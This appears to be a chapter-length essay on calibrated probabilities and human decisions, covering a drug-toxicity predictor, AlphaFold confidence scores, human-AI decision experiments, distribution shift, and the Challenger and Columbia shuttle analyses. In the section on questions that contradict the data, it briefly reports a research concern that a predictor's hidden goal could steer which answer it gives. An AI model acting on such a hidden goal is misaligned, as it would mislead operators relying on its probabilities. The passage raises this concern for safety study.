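The 99.4% chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰. In the independent case, the number of injuries has a 98% chance of falling between one and ten, so the team can plan for a small number. In the other case, the expected number is also five, but exactly five injuries cannot happen.

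To see where the variance comes from, let p be the drug's true injury rate, which may be unknown, and n the number of people treated. If the injuries are independent once p is fixed, then

variance = E[n p(1 − p)] + n² Var(p).

The first term reflects variation between people and grows in proportion to n, while the second reflects uncertainty about the drug and grows with n². Treating more people therefore makes the proportion injured more predictable only if p is known. If p is uncertain, every additional person is exposed to the same possible mistake.

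The difference matters for how to run the trial. A team might treat one person first and continue only if that person is unharmed. If the drug injures either everyone or no one, this precaution cuts the expected number of injuries from 5 to 0.05. If the risks are independent, it cuts the number only to about 4.8, because one person's outcome doesn't predict the next person's. A team can also make the opposite mistake and relax its monitoring after the first ten people are unharmed. With independent risks of 5%, the first ten would all be unharmed 60% of the time.

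Real drugs usually combine both kinds of uncertainty. The team's original 5% was the probability that its compound injures more than one patient in a thousand. Suppose that a harmful compound injures one patient in 200 and a harmless one injures nobody. A trial of 100 people then has a 2% chance of any injury, and a trial with no injuries lowers the probability that the compound is harmful only from 5% to 3%. A team that expected five injuries and sees none may wrongly conclude that the predictor was far too pessimistic.

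The natural remedy is to state both the chance that the compound is harmful (5%) and the risk to each patient if it is (one in 200). If the predictor accepts any true-or-false statement, the team can also find out which situation it is in by asking for the probability that participants 1 and 2 will both be injured. The answer is 0.25% if the risks are independent and 5% if the drug injures everyone or no one. The argument for these formats is arithmetical and doesn't show whether they change how people run trials.

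### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Scientists already use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system whose scores are easy to misread in several of these ways. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and gives each amino acid in the chain, or residue, a confidence score between 0 and 100, called the pLDDT. The score is a predicted value of a similarity measure, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% probability of being right, although it looks like it does.

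*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains the measure. It uses pairs of atoms up to 15 ångströms apart in the experimental structure (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of four shares, which are the percentages of these distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A residue with shares of 76%, 88%, 96% and 100% scores 90. This does not mean that the residue has a 90% probability of being in the right place.

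Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2 predictions with crystallographic experiments. Where AlphaFold's confidence score was above 90, the median error in a residue's position was 0.6 Å. But about 10% of these residues were more than 2 Å out, enough to matter to a chemist fitting a drug molecule into the protein. Two crystal structures of the same protein differed by more than 2 Å for 5% of residues. Terwilliger's team also checked side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, against 102 experimental maps. For residues scoring at least 70, the predicted side chain differed from the published structure in 20% of cases and was clearly incompatible with the map in 7%.

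Terwilliger and colleagues cite DeepMind's finding that the score is an unbiased estimate of the similarity measure, with a correlation of 0.76. But the measure is local, so if AlphaFold gets the shape of two parts of a protein right and the angle between them wrong, most short distances will still match and the scores can stay high. All the residues in the misplaced part are then wrong together. A biologist who assumes that one confident residue in ten is wrong in every protein is therefore treating shared errors as independent.

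The current system, AlphaFold 3, scores individual atoms as well as residues, but users can still apply a score to something it does not measure. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 predicts changes in shape caused by mutations. The predictions were about equally accurate at every level of confidence, and keeping only structures that scored 90 or more did not improve accuracy. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, found that the scores disagreed with experimental annotations for 32% of residues in 72 proteins with regions that have no fixed shape. Their study was a small preprint, and they attributed about a third of the disagreement to context.

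For complexes of several proteins, AlphaFold reports another score, the ipTM, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises confidence in how the proteins fit together. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) tested the ipTM as a probability of success under three standards: acceptable, medium and high quality. A single score cannot be the probability of success under each standard, since fewer predictions meet the high standard than the acceptable one. On 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of antibodies bound to their targets, the average gap between the score and the actual success rate was 15 percentage points for the acceptable standard and 33 for the high one.

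Recalibrating the scores separately for each standard shrank the gaps to between one and three points. This leaves the ranking of models unchanged apart from ties. A recalibration fitted to one collection of proteins often worked poorly on another, but about 30 known structures from the new collection were enough to bring the average gap below that of the raw scores at all three standards.

This is good evidence that developers can replace a score that only looks like a probability with a real probability of a named event. But Sagadinov and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the numbers and did not test whether biologists understood them better.

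## Whether people act well on calibrated confidence

Suppose the predictor is calibrated and the drug team understands exactly what its 5% means. If the team had nothing else to go on, acting well would be simple. It would use the costs to work out the probability at which the better action changes, then check whether 5% is above or below it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that this kind of rule makes the best use of a calibrated number on its own. But people may overreact or underreact to a probability, and they usually have knowledge of their own to combine with it.

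### Whether actions follow the numbers

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether people's actions follow calibrated predictions more closely than uncalibrated ones. In one task, 150 online workers imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a neural network's probability of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the other, 175 workers played loan officers. They read a borrower's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the outcome after each.

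Recalibrating the network cut its average calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but hardly affected what people did. The correlation between people's ratings and the predictions rose marginally in the rain task and fell slightly in the loan task. Reported trust in the network did not differ significantly either.

A further adjustment did change behaviour. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A stated probability p feels like

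w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans. At that value, a stated 5% feels like about 11%. They inverted the formula to make the displayed number feel like the calibrated one, so a 5% risk appears as roughly 1.6%. In both tasks, people's ratings followed the predictions significantly more closely when this correction was added to calibration than with calibration alone.

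A stronger correlation doesn't mean better decisions. Someone whose inclination to cancel rises steadily with the risk will have a high correlation even if they always wait until the risk is too high before cancelling. The experiment did not measure whether people's ratings suited their own costs, and in the rain task their pay did not depend on what they chose.

### Learning how far to trust an AI

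People do better when they can see how often the AI is right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people to watch short animations of coloured dots and say which colour was most common. Participants then saw an AI's answer with its confidence, and could change their own answer. They did this 100 times and learned the correct answer each time.

The five AIs in the experiment differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 50% the confidence is useless for telling them apart. Separation is closely related to resolution in the Brier score, and an AI can have high separation without being calibrated.

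| AI's accuracy | Separation | Participants alone | Participants with AI | Ideal user with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column applies a formula that Li and Steyvers derived for an ideal user, who follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. Let c be the user's accuracy alone and θ the AI's accuracy. Let d be the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The ideal user's accuracy is

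c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit means log-odds. The first term covers the cases where the user keeps their own answer, and the second those where they follow the AI and it is right. (With a separation of 50%, d is zero and the formula breaks down, but the ideal user simply follows the more accurate party.)

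Participants came within four percentage points of this ideal in every group. The formula assumes a user who is equally sure of every answer, so the best achievable result was probably somewhat higher. The AI with 55% accuracy helped people more than AIs with 66% accuracy whose confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because its own confidence nearly always revealed its mistakes.

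In a later experiment, *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) distorted the AI's confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants judged whether the AI was right and then immediately found out. The animation had equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful evidence. The AI was right half the time, and someone who knew how its confidence related to its accuracy could have judged 97% of the trials correctly.

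| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the trials, people used an overconfident AI as effectively as a standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who faced it were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Li and Steyvers modelled the perceived log-odds that the AI is right as b + w × (the stated log-odds), with b and w shifting slightly after each surprise. People who mastered the reversed scale ended with an average w of −2.15. Those who didn't ended near zero, which means they had learned to ignore the stated confidence but not to reverse it.

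Calibration may still matter even though these participants learned to make the correction themselves, because they had ideal conditions for learning. The distortion never changed, they saw the answer immediately, and right and wrong answers were equally common. A drug team gets slow, incomplete feedback, and even full results on 50 compounds rated at 5% would hardly distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 10%.

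### When the operator also knows something

Suppose one of the team's chemists decides whether each compound worries her before she sees the prediction. Some compounds worry her because they contain a fragment with a bad reputation. The predictor also takes this fragment into account, and gives those compounds a 20% chance of being harmful. Others worry her because of an odd result in an unpublished experiment, which is not in the predictor's data. The table shows how many of 1,000 compounds turn out to be harmful.

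| | Chemist not worried | Chemist worried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor returns 5% | 20 of 750 (3%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Predictor returns 20% | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 40 of 850 (5%) | 40 of 150 (27%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated, and the chemist's worry is a useful warning. But the most dangerous compounds are the ones with the lower rating that worry her, because she is then worried about the unpublished result. When the rating is 20%, she is worried about the fragment, which the predictor has already taken into account.

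Suppose dropping a harmless compound means a loss of 30 units and going ahead with a harmful one means a loss of 100. Dropping a compound is then worthwhile if its risk exceeds 30/130, or about 23%. Only the 50 compounds that worry the chemist and have a rating of 5% exceed this threshold, so the team should drop only those. Hardly anyone would do this, because a person who drops a worrying compound rated at 5% will surely drop a worrying one rated at 20%. The best rule that respects this ordering is to drop all 150 worrying compounds, which leads to a loss of 7,300 units, compared with 6,900 under the ideal rule.

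Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule monotone if raising the person's or the AI's confidence never changes a decision to act into a decision not to act. They assume that rational people follow monotone rules. They prove that in infinitely many situations, the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true frequency, but every monotone rule is suboptimal. This can happen even if the AI's confidence is the exact probability given everything in its data.

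The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common or serious. In the example, the problem arises only if the threshold for dropping a compound lies between 20% and 40%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is what they call human-alignment. If both the person and the AI are more confident about one group of cases than about another, the outcome must be at least as frequent in that group. With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal. If the worst violation is α, then roughly speaking the best monotone rule loses at most

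α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 3/2 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

per decision, where u(t, y) is the value of decision t when the outcome is y. The chemist's table has a violation of 0.2, the difference between 40% and 20%, which gives a limit of 29 units per compound. The actual loss is 0.4 units, so the limit can be very loose.

Calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. This is a case of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed. The predictor would need an input recording whether the chemist was worried. It would then return 40% for the compounds with the odd result, and the team could drop everything above 23%.

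Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising an American city from a photograph. In all four tasks, people judged better after seeing the AI's confidence, but they beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best. The tasks differed in other ways too, and the researchers advised caution about this result.

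*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a game with piles of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile, saw the AI's probability of red, and could then revise their guess. The AI's original probabilities were calibrated by design. The experimenters skewed the sample of 21 cards to shift participants' own confidence, which varied how well it aligned with the AI's.

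When their first guess was the worse bet, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often. But skewing the cards also changed what participants knew about the pile. In a fairer test, another group got the same skewed cards as the worst-aligned group, and the AI was recalibrated for four levels of participants' confidence. Recalibration reduced the largest alignment violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong only where the first guess was already the better bet.

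Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well the best monotone rule would have done in each group and found almost no difference, so the 2023 theorem does not explain the 15-point difference. Perhaps alignment mainly makes a good rule easier to find. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) develops this idea for a decision-maker who learns from repeated cases. If the person's confidence has four levels and the AI's has ten, then without alignment the person must learn the right action for each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four thresholds for the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own.

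More generally, suppose the person's confidence has |H| levels and the AI's has |B|. Without alignment, the total loss from having to learn over T decisions can grow in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T). With perfect alignment, a suitable method keeps this loss to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), regardless of |B|.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on records of people's judgements from the two earlier studies. The algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster on every task except guessing incomes from census data, where the alignment was poor. These results don't show that people learn in the same way. The theory also assumes that the decision-maker finds out every outcome, which a drug team rarely does.

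### Experts and harder problems

Most participants in these experiments were lay people recruited online, who did a short task and earned at most a few pence or cents for each good answer. None of them faced a small probability of a grave outcome, as the drug team does. Professionals might use an AI's probabilities more carefully, but they might also be more attached to their own judgement.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists on chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failing to account for the overlap between the two.

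Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The AI's reading of an X-ray raises the probability to 50%, which multiplies the odds by nine. A radiologist who sees nothing informative in the image should also arrive at 50%. If she gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by only three (the square root of nine) and arrives at 25%.

Suppose her own reading also points to 50%. If her evidence is independent of the AI's, she should multiply the prior odds by nine twice, which gives 90%. But if she and the AI are both responding to the same shadow, she should stay at 50%, because going higher would count the same evidence twice. The chemist would make the same mistake if she took a rating of 20% as confirmation of her worry about the fragment. Telling people to trust the AI more would help with the underweighting but could make the double counting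 worse.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually best to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

Whether probabilities help may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten problems each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. On visual puzzles, which ask for the missing panel of a pattern, people averaged 25% alone and between 54% and 61% with different forms of AI support. Those who saw the AI's probabilities did best, but not significantly better than those who saw only its answer. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw the probabilities scored 47%, no better than the 48.5% of people who saw only the AI's answer. Those given a written explanation from a language model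 scored 72.5%.

These comparisons had only 20 people per condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The problems were also chosen so that the AI was wrong on four in ten, which would have upset any calibration its probabilities had. In a smaller study of 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then an explanation. The answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation then made people more confident but no more accurate.

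Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and used the participant's answer otherwise. The figure was 69.5%, higher than in any of the groups. They calculated this afterwards from one group's answers, so the method still needs a proper test, but like the radiologists' results, the figure supports dividing cases between the AI and people.

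### Whether a distorted number can work better

If people give an AI's predictions too little weight, its designers could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people made more accurate final decisions across several tasks when the AI displayed more confidence than its accuracy justified.

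In the X-ray example, the radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight would arrive at the correct 50% if the AI displayed 90%, but a colleague who weighs the evidence properly would arrive at 90%. For exaggeration to help more generally, users would therefore have to underweight the AI by similar and fairly stable amounts. The AI would also have to be right more often than the users in the cases where the exaggeration changes their minds.

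Users would also have to keep taking the displayed numbers at face value. The participants in *Learning to Trust* had largely adjusted to an overconfident AI within 50 trials, so the benefit might fade wherever people get good feedback. Nor could anyone use the displayed numbers in a calculation. Nizri and colleagues' prospect-theory display shows 1.6% for a 5% risk, and a team that multiplied this by the cost of a liver injury would underestimate its expected loss by a factor of about three.

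The most helpful distortion may also depend on whether people are making a decision or learning a skill. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and then took a test without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

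Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability component of their Brier score improved from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores barely changed. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, from just under 70%. The novices were initially far too confident, and seeing the cautious probabilities made their confidence less extreme overall, but they did not learn which cells were hard to classify.

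The cautious display thus helped because the learners were overconfident. People who are already too hesitant would presumably get worse with it. The test took place in the same session and without the AI, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or whether cautious numbers help people while they use the AI. For that situation, the result of Vodrahalli and colleagues favours exaggerating the AI's confidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends that designers keep the calibrated probability available to users and openly label any version they have altered for teaching.

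## Asking about cases unlike the data

A calibration claim holds for a reference population, and nothing so far supports extending it to cases of another kind. Drug teams constantly ask about such cases, because their job is to find compounds nobody has tried. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases in a predictor's training or test data and the cases an operator asks about. A shift can take three forms, described here in terms of x, what the team tells the predictor about a compound, and y, whether the compound is harmful.

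In the first, the mix of inputs changes, but P(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, stays the same. This happened when more of the compounds rated at 5% came from the new chemical class. A predictor that took the class as an input and gave the right risk for each class would need no correction. But predictors tend to be least accurate on the inputs they have the least data for, and after a shift, most of the questions can be about those inputs.

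In the second, the relation itself changes. The liver predictor relied on cell tests that harmful compounds pass 20% of the time. If a new laboratory runs the tests less carefully, so that harmful compounds pass 50% of the time, a pass leaves a risk of

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 12%, not 5%.

The laboratory's report looks the same as before, so the team can't detect the problem from the question. They can discover it only by following up on the compounds or by knowing something about the laboratory.

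In the third, the predictor has no data on similar cases. For example, the compound might belong to a chemical family that nobody has tested. The prediction is then an extrapolation, with no observed frequency to compare it with.

Operators make an error when they trust a prediction about a new kind of compound as much as one about a familiar compound, if the team knew or could have known the difference. Asking about such a compound is not itself an error, and may be the best use of a predictor.

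### How uncertainty should grow

A Bayesian predictor averages over all the theories that fit its data. These theories give similar answers near the data but can disagree further away, and the average should reflect that disagreement.

Suppose that in a dataset, the risk of liver injury falls from 20% to 5% as some chemical measurement rises from 1 to 2, and no compound in the dataset measures above 2. If the log-odds keep falling at the same rate, the risk at 6 is about 1 in 10,000. A theory in which the risk levels off at 5% above 2 fits the data equally well. If that theory has even 10% of the posterior weight, the risk at 6, averaged over the two theories, is about 0.5%, or fifty times the first estimate.

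On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers spent three hours discussing the next day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and the lowest at any earlier launch was 53°F. They were worried about the O-rings, which seal the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley describe the debate in an account reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*. The participants looked at a plot of earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear effect of temperature, but the plot left out every flight without damage. Some wanted to wait until the temperature was above 53°F. The rocket's manufacturer recommended launching, and Challenger exploded shortly after take-off because a joint failed.

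In 1989 Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an analysis using only data available before the Challenger launch. Using all 23 earlier flights, they found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F.

In one step of their analysis, they estimated the probability that the main O-ring in any given joint would erode at 31°F. Their estimate averaged 88%, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, calculated that an interval this narrow carried as much information as about three observations of joints at 31°F, although there were no observations at that temperature. He then averaged over six models, weighting each by its posterior probability.

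| Model of O-ring erosion | Posterior weight | Average estimate at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve in temperature (the 1989 choice) | 29% | 90% |
| Probit curve in temperature | 30% | 85% |
| Complementary log-log curve in temperature | 28% | 97% |
| Logistic, with test pressure added | 6% | 88% |
| Logistic, with squared temperature added | 6% | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 5% |

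Apart from the last, the models were nearly indistinguishable over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown. Averaging them widened the 90% interval to 33–100%, which is about as informative as a single observation. Draper found that the extra uncertainty strengthened the case against launching, so the decision would not have changed.

The average estimate, however, was still 88%. An operator who asked only whether a particular joint would erode would have received the same number from the single model as from all six, with no sign that one answer was less certain. Asking about several joints at once would have shown the difference. Draper's figures imply that the chance of none of the six joints eroding is about 0.5% under the 1989 model and 2% under the six-model average.

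Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argued that models such as logistic regression are inherently unsuited to forecasts outside the sampled range. They proposed using expert judgement to extend the model and reporting a separate probability for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. This format seems better for a decision that depends on an extrapolation, because the operator can see which assumption matters.

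Averaging over models doesn't always add enough uncertainty. In 1980 a working group at Stanford forecast oil prices using ten economic models and twelve scenarios. Its main scenario implied a 1986 price of between $27 and $51 a barrel. When Draper later averaged over all the scenarios and added an allowance for each model's error, the forecast still gave only a 1% chance of a price below about $14. The actual price was about $13. Far from the data, a Bayesian answer depends heavily on the prior. The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, and the theory that a trend will continue is often short.

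### What a neural network may do instead

The Scientist AI's neural network only approximates the posterior, and its uncertainty may not grow as it should for cases unlike the data. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the fast answers of such networks as potentially "brittle out of distribution". One reason is that many common types of network compute functions made of straight-line pieces, so their log-odds follow a straight line far enough from the data, as in the first theory of the liver example. Such a network can return a probability very close to 0 or 1 for a compound unlike any in its training data.

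In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe two errors that limited training can cause. The network may get the details of a theory slightly wrong or miss a good theory altogether. They compare training to exploring a landscape with only an altimeter. The mountains are the probable theories, and the explorer can never be sure of having found them all.

They suggest addressing the first error by putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and applying a stricter safety threshold where the intervals are wide. They suggest addressing the second by giving the system every theory that scientists have proposed. This might have worked for the O-rings, where all six models were standard. It offers less protection when a compound harms the liver through a mechanism nobody has thought of. A network that misses a theory may also return a narrow interval, because the interval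 doesn't account for the missing theory.

The design includes a slower mode in which the system generates possible explanations and averages over them before answering. This should help with difficult questions, as long as the right explanation is among those it generates.

### Questions that contradict the data

Some questions have no correct answer at all. The probability of y given x is defined as

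P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

If x contradicts what the predictor takes as certain, both probabilities on the right are zero, and 0/0 does not determine a value. Bengio and colleagues point out that every answer then satisfies the training objective equally well. Their main concern is that a hidden goal could influence which answer the predictor gives. An honest operator has the simpler problem that the predictor may return a meaningless number, such as 5%.

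A team could ask such a question by accident, for example by typing that a compound failed a test when the dataset records a pass as a direct observation. More often, the team would describe something very improbable rather than impossible, such as a dose entered in grams instead of milligrams. If P(x) is one in a billion and P(x and y) is 0.2 in a billion, the probability of y given x should be 20%. An error of 0.5 in a billion in P(x and y) would raise it to 70%.

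The team can still ask hypothetical questions, such as what would happen at a dose nobody has given, as long as the scenario is consistent with the data. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject impossible premises, and also very improbable ones, especially when harm could result.

### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. The piece was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, according to a NASA case study (2013). Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and its crew of seven died. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in detail how engineers had assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

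Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the foam's size and speed from launch video, with what the Board called remarkable accuracy. They then turned to Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its velocity at right angles to the surface, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. If the ratio of L to d stays the same, the predicted depth is proportional to d.

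The formula began in 1966 as an equation for damage from tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adapted it to the shuttle's tiles. They normally used it on launch day to judge whether small pieces of ice could cause damage. Nobody had tested it with large debris because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle.

| | Tested or validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
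| Diameter | 0.4–2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1–3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam was about 400 times larger than the largest test projectile. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam but did not consult the more experienced team at another Boeing site.

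Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the shuttle's aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles, which led them to regard it as conservative. The formula also ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

The first reason holds only if an error found in small cases has the same direction in a case 400 times larger. But the Board noted that Crater was known to be conservative only within its validated limits, and that its precision outside them was unknown. The second reason is better, because the formula does leave out the stronger layer, but no test had shown that this layer would stop a block of foam this size.

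Crater dealt only with tiles. The front edge of the wing was made of panels of a different heat-resistant material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For these the engineers used a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 tests with pieces of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. According to the formula, an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. Of 15 possible strikes the engineers considered, only one hit the panels, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that this strike would not penetrate. Some of them were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

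This was the more serious mistake. According to the Board's summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the foam breached the front edge of the wing, and this breach destroyed the shuttle. Crater's alarming result concerned tiles, so accepting it would not have been a correct diagnosis. The better conclusion was that neither formula could settle the question and that someone should look at the wing. Engineers and a manager made three requests for images of Columbia in orbit, but senior managers declined to obtain them.

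The accident cannot be blamed on these formulas alone. Before any analysis began, managers had recorded their view that the strike was not a safety problem, and the engineers never fully explained to them the assumptions behind their results. Columbia's engineers could also have resolved much of their uncertainty with a photograph, whereas Challenger's had no data for the conditions in which it launched.

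### Why clinical models fail at new hospitals

Medical prediction models often work well at the hospital that supplied their data and much less well elsewhere. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that we should normally expect this. They count the same hospital at a later time as a new site. Adding a second hospital's data usually restores the model's performance there, but its performance at a third can still be close to random.

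The field has had this problem from the start. The first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, introduced by the physician Homer Warner in 1961, failed on outside data. By the early 1980s Tim de Dombal, another pioneer, doubted that a diagnostic system built from one site's data could work at others.

Sometimes only the frequency of the disease differs. A model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have an infection might give one patient a 50% risk. At a hospital where 2% have it, the same evidence supports only about 15%. This is fairly easy to correct by adjusting the odds for the new base rate, at least in simple models.

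Differences in how hospitals collect data are harder to fix. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a blood test only when they suspect infection. A model can learn that the order itself is a warning sign, whatever the result. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the order is not evidence of infection, but the model still raises its risk estimate for every patient. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can learn what it means clinically that an X-ray came from a particular machine. They don't regard this as cheating, since doctors also want to know who ordered a test and why. But such patterns are much less stable than the biology of a disease.

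A model's developer and its users may also define the predicted outcome differently. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, sells a widely known model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its performance fell when outside researchers tested it, and Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data. A hospital that wanted the more careful definition had good reason to be disappointed, but part of the problem was that it and the developer meant different things by "sepsis".

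Developers can remove the unstable patterns, but losing useful information usually makes the model less accurate. They can also train on data from several hospitals and test on one they left out. Lasko and colleagues suspect that differences inherent in clinical practice cause many of the failures, but they knew of no experiment that measured how much those differences matter compared with ordinary mistakes in building the model.

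An operator's most direct remedy is to test the model on local cases. A few dozen may be enough, as in Sagadinov and colleagues' recalibration of AlphaFold's scores, but rare outcomes such as serious liver injury would require far more.

### Searching for the best candidate

Operators can also create a shift themselves by how they use the predictor. A team that asks about thousands of compounds and keeps the one with the best score is selecting for high quality, but also for prediction errors that make a compound look better than it is.

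Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a true value V, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's score is S = V + E, where the error E is independent of V and has the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Because V and E have the same distribution, on average half of the best score is error, and the top-scoring candidate's expected true value is only about 2.3.

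When an operator picks the candidate with the highest predicted score, that score is too high on average, even if each score was unbiased before the selection. The overestimate grows as the operator searches more candidates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

| Number of candidates | Average best score | Average true value of the winner |
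|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

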